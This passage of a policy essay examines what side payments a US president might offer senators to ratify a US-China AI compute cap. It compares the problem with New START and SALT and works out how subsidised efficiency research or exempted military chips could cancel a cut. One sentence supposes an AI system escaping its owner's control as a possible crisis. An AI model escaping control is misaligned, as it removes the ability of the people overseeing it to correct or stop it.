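The 2010 bargain did not make the next one easier, and no deeper treaty followed. Krepon, an arms control analyst, thought the deal had strengthened the weapons laboratories and so established "conditions for deeper reductions down the road". After the vote, Physics Today warned that further agreements might be difficult and quoted two analysts who concluded that arms control was now "fair game in domestic politics".

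The companies that would lose from a compute cap also have far more at stake than anyone did in New START. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. At that rate, they take less than seven weeks to spend $85 billion, the amount Obama promised over ten years.

Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not apply to subjects like trade, where an agreement creates economic winners and losers. Few interest groups lobby on arms control. When many groups lobby on an issue, a president has more people to compensate, and legislators can learn about the agreement from lobbyists instead of relying on the president or an expert colleague. An agreement to reduce AI compute would resemble a trade agreement in this respect. Winning over one respected senator, as Obama tried to do with Jon Kyl, might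 do little to reduce opposition from AI companies.

Skeptics could also stop a treaty with only 34 votes. In September 2026, 17 senators, all Democrats, urged Trump to seek an AI agreement with China. In their letter, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for rules on testing, human control and technical verification. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The signers make up about a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty could require, although some senators who didn't sign may also agree.

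Opposition comes from both parties. In November 2025, Senator Coons, a Delaware Democrat, announced a bipartisan resolution stating that American dominance in AI is vital to prosperity and national security, and that American companies must build the world's most powerful supercomputers in the United States (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). A senator could support both that resolution and a pause if both countries had to stop, but would find it harder to support a deep cut in American computing.

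Not all Republicans oppose restraint. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to advance an AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so his failure does not show how a majority would have voted.

### Why the price could be low

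A president with a hawkish reputation might have to offer skeptics very little. Trump is not seeking a cap. Enikos (2026), citing Politico, reports that in a September speech to the United Nations he rejected limits on AI development. But if he changed his mind, senators might conclude that he had seen convincing evidence of danger. Many Democrats would probably support him, as they supported George W. Bush on the Moscow Treaty.

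The comparison with nuclear hawks is incomplete, because a president can be a hawk about China without being skeptical of the danger from AI. Being a hawk would reassure senators who feared Chinese cheating, but senators who thought the danger from AI was imaginary would want to know why the president had come to believe in it.

A crisis could also persuade skeptics without a side payment. Finke cites John F. Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and argues that such fears led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have refused. But less than a year later, Kennedy still had to make promises to the Joint Chiefs to win approval for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so fear of war at most reduced what he had to promise.

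The kind of crisis would matter too. If an AI system escaped its owner's control, both countries might want limits. But a Chinese attack that used AI would probably ruin the chances of ratifying a compute agreement, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did for SALT II. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) already cite one such attack as an argument against negotiating in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They write that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 to attack about 30 organizations and got into roughly four.

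A president could also avoid the two-thirds vote by using an executive agreement, which Legis1, a website about Congress, says presidents increasingly prefer. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation, though it concedes that some measures may need Congress. The companies would still have the same losses and could sue. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and judges would have to decide whether an order to leave chips idle counts as taking them. If it does, the government would owe compensation by law, so a president could not offer it in exchange for votes.

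### How a payment can undo the cut

The number of chips matters less than what people can do with them. Engineers call this effective compute, the amount of physical compute multiplied by what each unit achieves.

Suppose the amount of compute and what each unit achieves both start at 1, and an agreement halves the compute. To win votes for it, the president funds research that doubles what each unit achieves. Effective compute is still 0.5 × 2 = 1, so companies could train models just as capable as before with fewer chips. To cancel a cut, the research must multiply what each unit achieves by 1 divided by the share of compute that remains.

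| Cut in compute | Compute left | Gain per unit that cancels the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 90% | 0.10 | 10 times |

Researchers would make some progress without a subsidy, so the payment would cause only part of the gain in effective compute. If each unit of compute would have achieved 1.5 times as much anyway, effective compute without the subsidy would be 0.75, and the payment would account for only the rise from 0.75 to 1. But a deeper cut needs a larger payment, and if the president pays for its approval with research money, that money also helps to offset the cut.

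Obama's modernization funding did not have this effect because it went to maintaining and replacing weapons within fixed limits. A new submarine might be quieter and a refurbished warhead more reliable, but the United States still could not deploy more than 1,550 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

The SALT I agreement of 1972 is a closer match for a limit on AI chips. It restricted missile launchers, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on adding warheads to each missile. A limit on the number of chips would likewise leave companies free to get more from each one.

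### Money for security and safety research

This is the nearest equivalent of the money for the weapons laboratories in 2010. Universities, government laboratories and defense contractors would accept it. Some companies that warn about China want public money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget and won large defense contracts in the same period, with Palantir's worth up to $10 billion. Companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, which each plan to spend about $200 billion in 2026, would be much harder to win over.

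Safety research could also weaken the cap, because it often teaches engineers how to make better models. The AI Futures Project has published rough figures for this in a proposal that would make companies divide their compute as follows:

- at least 70 percent for serving customers;
- at least 25 percent for safety research;
- the remaining 5 percent for improving their models.

The group assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute, doubling the effort that goes into making models more powerful. The 5 percent is not a measurement, but it comes from people who want the safety research.

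Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used its safety allowance to improve its own products would then have to share the improvement with its rivals. This removes much of the incentive to cheat, but the improvement could still spread, and other countries could read the papers too.

Money for security would be a safer side payment, because research on protecting models from theft or finding hidden chips adds less to what models can do. Research on verification could also answer one of the skeptics' main objections, as the promise of better detection did in 1963. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes public research programs on verification alongside tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which hawks already want.

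The money would have to produce results before the vote. Otherwise, senators might doubt what it funded, as they doubted the unproven substitute for nuclear testing in 1999. Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system and expanding it later, which would give senators something to judge. This would not satisfy Dodge and Hochberg, who think meaningful verification is almost impossible against a hostile government. Some skeptics, such as Dodge, who also criticized New START in 2010, would oppose a deal whatever side payment they were offered.

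### Protected compute for defense and medicine

In 2010 the Senate made Obama certify that he intended to keep missiles, submarines and bombers. A president could similarly promise to exempt the armed forces and medical research from a compute cut. The Pentagon, hospitals, drug companies and many senators would welcome this promise, and it would be easier to defend in public than a payment to technology investors.

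A promise to reserve chips for the military could weaken the cut, depending on whether the agreement counted those chips toward its limit. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 chips and agrees to keep 500,000, and the president promises 100,000 to the military. If those chips count toward the limit, everyone else shares 400,000 and the cut is still 50 percent. If they do not count, the country keeps 600,000 and the cut is only 40 percent.

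New START worked in the first way, since new weapons had to fit under the old limits. Under that approach, somebody else has to give up what the military keeps. If the civilian companies in this example owned all the chips before, they lose 60 percent of them instead of 50. They would probably ask for more compensation.

It would also be hard to ensure that protected chips were used only for their stated purpose. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can write a legal brief, draft an email scam and help design a protein on the same day, without any change an inspector could see. They offer this as a reason to reject limits altogether, but it is a stronger argument against exemptions, which depend on what people do with the chips, than against a simple limit on the number of chips. An agreement could restrict protected chips to approved models, though the military would probably object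 to telling China which models it had approved.

### Compensation for idle chips

Cloud companies and their investors would probably accept compensation for compute reductions if it was high enough. New START has no close counterpart to this payment, because the government owned the weapons it retired.

Compensating the companies could be very expensive. Paying for half of the $670 billion that the largest companies are spending in 2026 would take $335 billion, about four times what Obama promised for the weapons complex over a decade. That would cover one year's construction and none of the profit the companies expected. But owners might lose less than half of their income, because a shortage would let them charge more for the chips that still ran. Nvidia would lose future sales and might get no compensation, since it does not own most of the chips it has sold.

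A promise of compensation might also encourage companies to build more before the cap began. The government could avoid this by paying only for chips that companies had bought before a date in the past.

Deciding what to do with the chips afterwards is harder, because two groups of skeptics would want the same money spent on opposite things. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder", because companies could develop AI very quickly with it if an agreement collapsed. Skeptics who worried about that danger would want the chips destroyed. Senators who expected China to cheat would want them kept in storage, as Pentagon planners kept spare warheads, so that the United States could catch up.

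Letting owners use the chips to serve customers would cost the government much less. But the chips would still work, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody was using them for training.

Paying more than the market price for chips that inspectors do not know about would help the agreement more directly. A smuggler or a small company might sell at that price, and the government would learn where the chips had been. Each purchase would also leave fewer chips for secret training.

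### Written assurances

A president could promise in writing, as Obama did on missile defense, that a compute agreement would not restrict certain uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, weather forecasting or everyday use of existing chatbots. Senators could put the promise into a resolution of ratification or a law. Companies that use AI but do not train large models would have good reason to want this protection.

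A promise that companies may use existing models freely would have to be narrow. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could have an outside customer generate training data and send it back, so it proposes banning companies from buying such data or training on their customers' data. A promise that did not mention these restrictions could leave a large loophole in the cap.

Other skeptics might want privacy protections. Plan A would let governments monitor most AI use, though it would allow some companies to delete users' questions without keeping a record. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls this privacy guarantee "completely detachable" and predicts that governments will drop it. Skeptics who remembered the canceled fourth phase of Obama's missile defense in Europe would want the guarantee written into law and enforceable in court.

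### Freedom to build

Some opponents most want permission to build and sell, which public money does not give them. A president could offer them this permission in areas the agreement did not cover.

One possible side payment is a federal law that overrides state AI regulation. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* predicts that Republicans who want to pass such a law through the normal legislative process will have to combine it with substantive federal AI policy, because they need votes from Democratic senators. That policy could be a compute cap, which would give supporters of restraint a limit on compute in exchange for a single set of national rules for AI companies.

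This concession would not necessarily undo the cut, since most state AI laws do not restrict the number of chips. But it could lose other votes, because many senators want to protect their states' powers and some supporters of a cap like the state laws. Carter had a similar problem when his larger defense budget annoyed senators who favored arms control.

Faster permits for power plants are another possible side payment. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) argues that private investors can supply enough money for AI but that companies are running short of power. It cites an estimate by Anthropic that AI will need 50 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Under a limit on training, faster permits would be valuable because companies could use the extra power to serve more customers. Under a strict limit on chips, they would be worth much less, and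 under a loose one, they would help companies fill data centers the agreement was supposed to discourage.

Hawks would probably ask for stricter controls on chip exports. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China hardware, software, cloud services and skilled workers. Anthropic, which is much more worried about AI than they are, also wants tighter controls so that democracies can secure a large lead by 2028. These controls would not undo a cut in American compute. But the United States would be seeking its skeptics' support by putting China at a disadvantage, which Obama did not do to Russia when he funded laboratories in New Mexico. Controls on sales to countries outside the agreement would cause less trouble, since China might also want to keep chips away from governments that had accepted no limits.

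### Ownership and speed

The government could promise to modernize nuclear weapons because it owned them and chose what to buy. Private owners of AI compute would decide for themselves whether to accept an offer, and each could sue, lobby or move investment abroad.

A reader's comment on the *AI 2040* announcement argues that the scenario ignores an obvious alternative, a government takeover of the AI companies. The government would then control the chips much as it controls its missiles, and the president could give orders instead of buying cooperation. But shareholders would still demand payment, and many senators who dislike a compute cap would dislike nationalization even more.

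Obama's ten-year plan also suited weapons that take a decade or more to build, but AI changes too fast for such a plan. Finke notes that builders have completed a large data center in about four months, while the government is still working on the uranium plant it promised for 2020. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States alone stopped developing AI. A senator worried about the first year of an agreement would gain little from a research program that delivered results in the eighth. Payments for an AI agreement would need to arrive within months, but Congress usually decides on spending once a year.

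### How China would read the payment

Moscow seems not to have objected to the spending Carter and Obama offered, but another country might. Kreps and colleagues write that if that country could insist on limits to military activities outside the treaty, a president might in some cases be unable to use side payments at all.

China would have good reason to insist, because subsidized algorithms or a separate reserve of military chips could give the United States more AI than the agreement was meant to allow. Chinese officials could work this out by multiplying the compute by the gain in efficiency, as in the example above, without assuming bad faith.

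Other countries in the agreement might respond to a US exemption as Russia's parliament did to the Senate's missile defense assurances, by writing a matching right into their own law. If the United States exempted 100,000 military chips, China could do the same. Each exemption might satisfy skeptics at home, but together they would reduce what the agreement covers.

Compensation for destroyed chips would be much easier for China to accept, since it would pay an American company to have less compute. Money for verification would also cause little alarm if both countries could use the results. A president could reduce suspicion by telling China about the payments before signing, although skeptics in the Senate might then complain that he had negotiated the American budget with a rival.

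### Should payment depend on compliance?

Kyl voted against the treaty in 2010, and the laboratories kept the money. Congress could make that outcome less likely by releasing the payment only when an agreement enters into force. Opponents who wanted the money would then need the agreement to pass, but any one of them could still vote no and hope others voted yes.

Chip owners could receive compensation each year, after inspectors confirmed they were obeying the cap. A company that trained a prohibited model would lose the money. This would also give owners a reason not to undermine the agreement. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition would loosen the limits, even if doing so defeated the condition's purpose.

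He also sees the opposite danger, that somebody may try to preserve an agreement after AI has become safe. A company that earned more from idle chips than from working ones would have a reason to do this. The government could pay less than the chips would earn in use, but then the company would go back to lobbying for a higher limit. Yearly payments would also give the company a reason to hide violations, so it could not be allowed to pay or choose the inspectors.

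Some skeptics would want the limits to lapse if Congress failed to pay, and they could point to the shortfalls after 2010. But then one budget dispute could end an agreement with China, which would have little reason to give up chips on those terms. Congress could instead provide all the compensation at the start and release it in yearly payments, much as Kyl wanted for the two nuclear buildings.

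Skeptics would probably also want the payments to account for Chinese cheating. If China broke the agreement and the United States withdrew, companies could use their chips again and compensation could stop. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, and companies would need most of that time to bring stored chips back into service. The government could not recover research money it had already spent, and the knowledge would remain in use even if the agreement ended.
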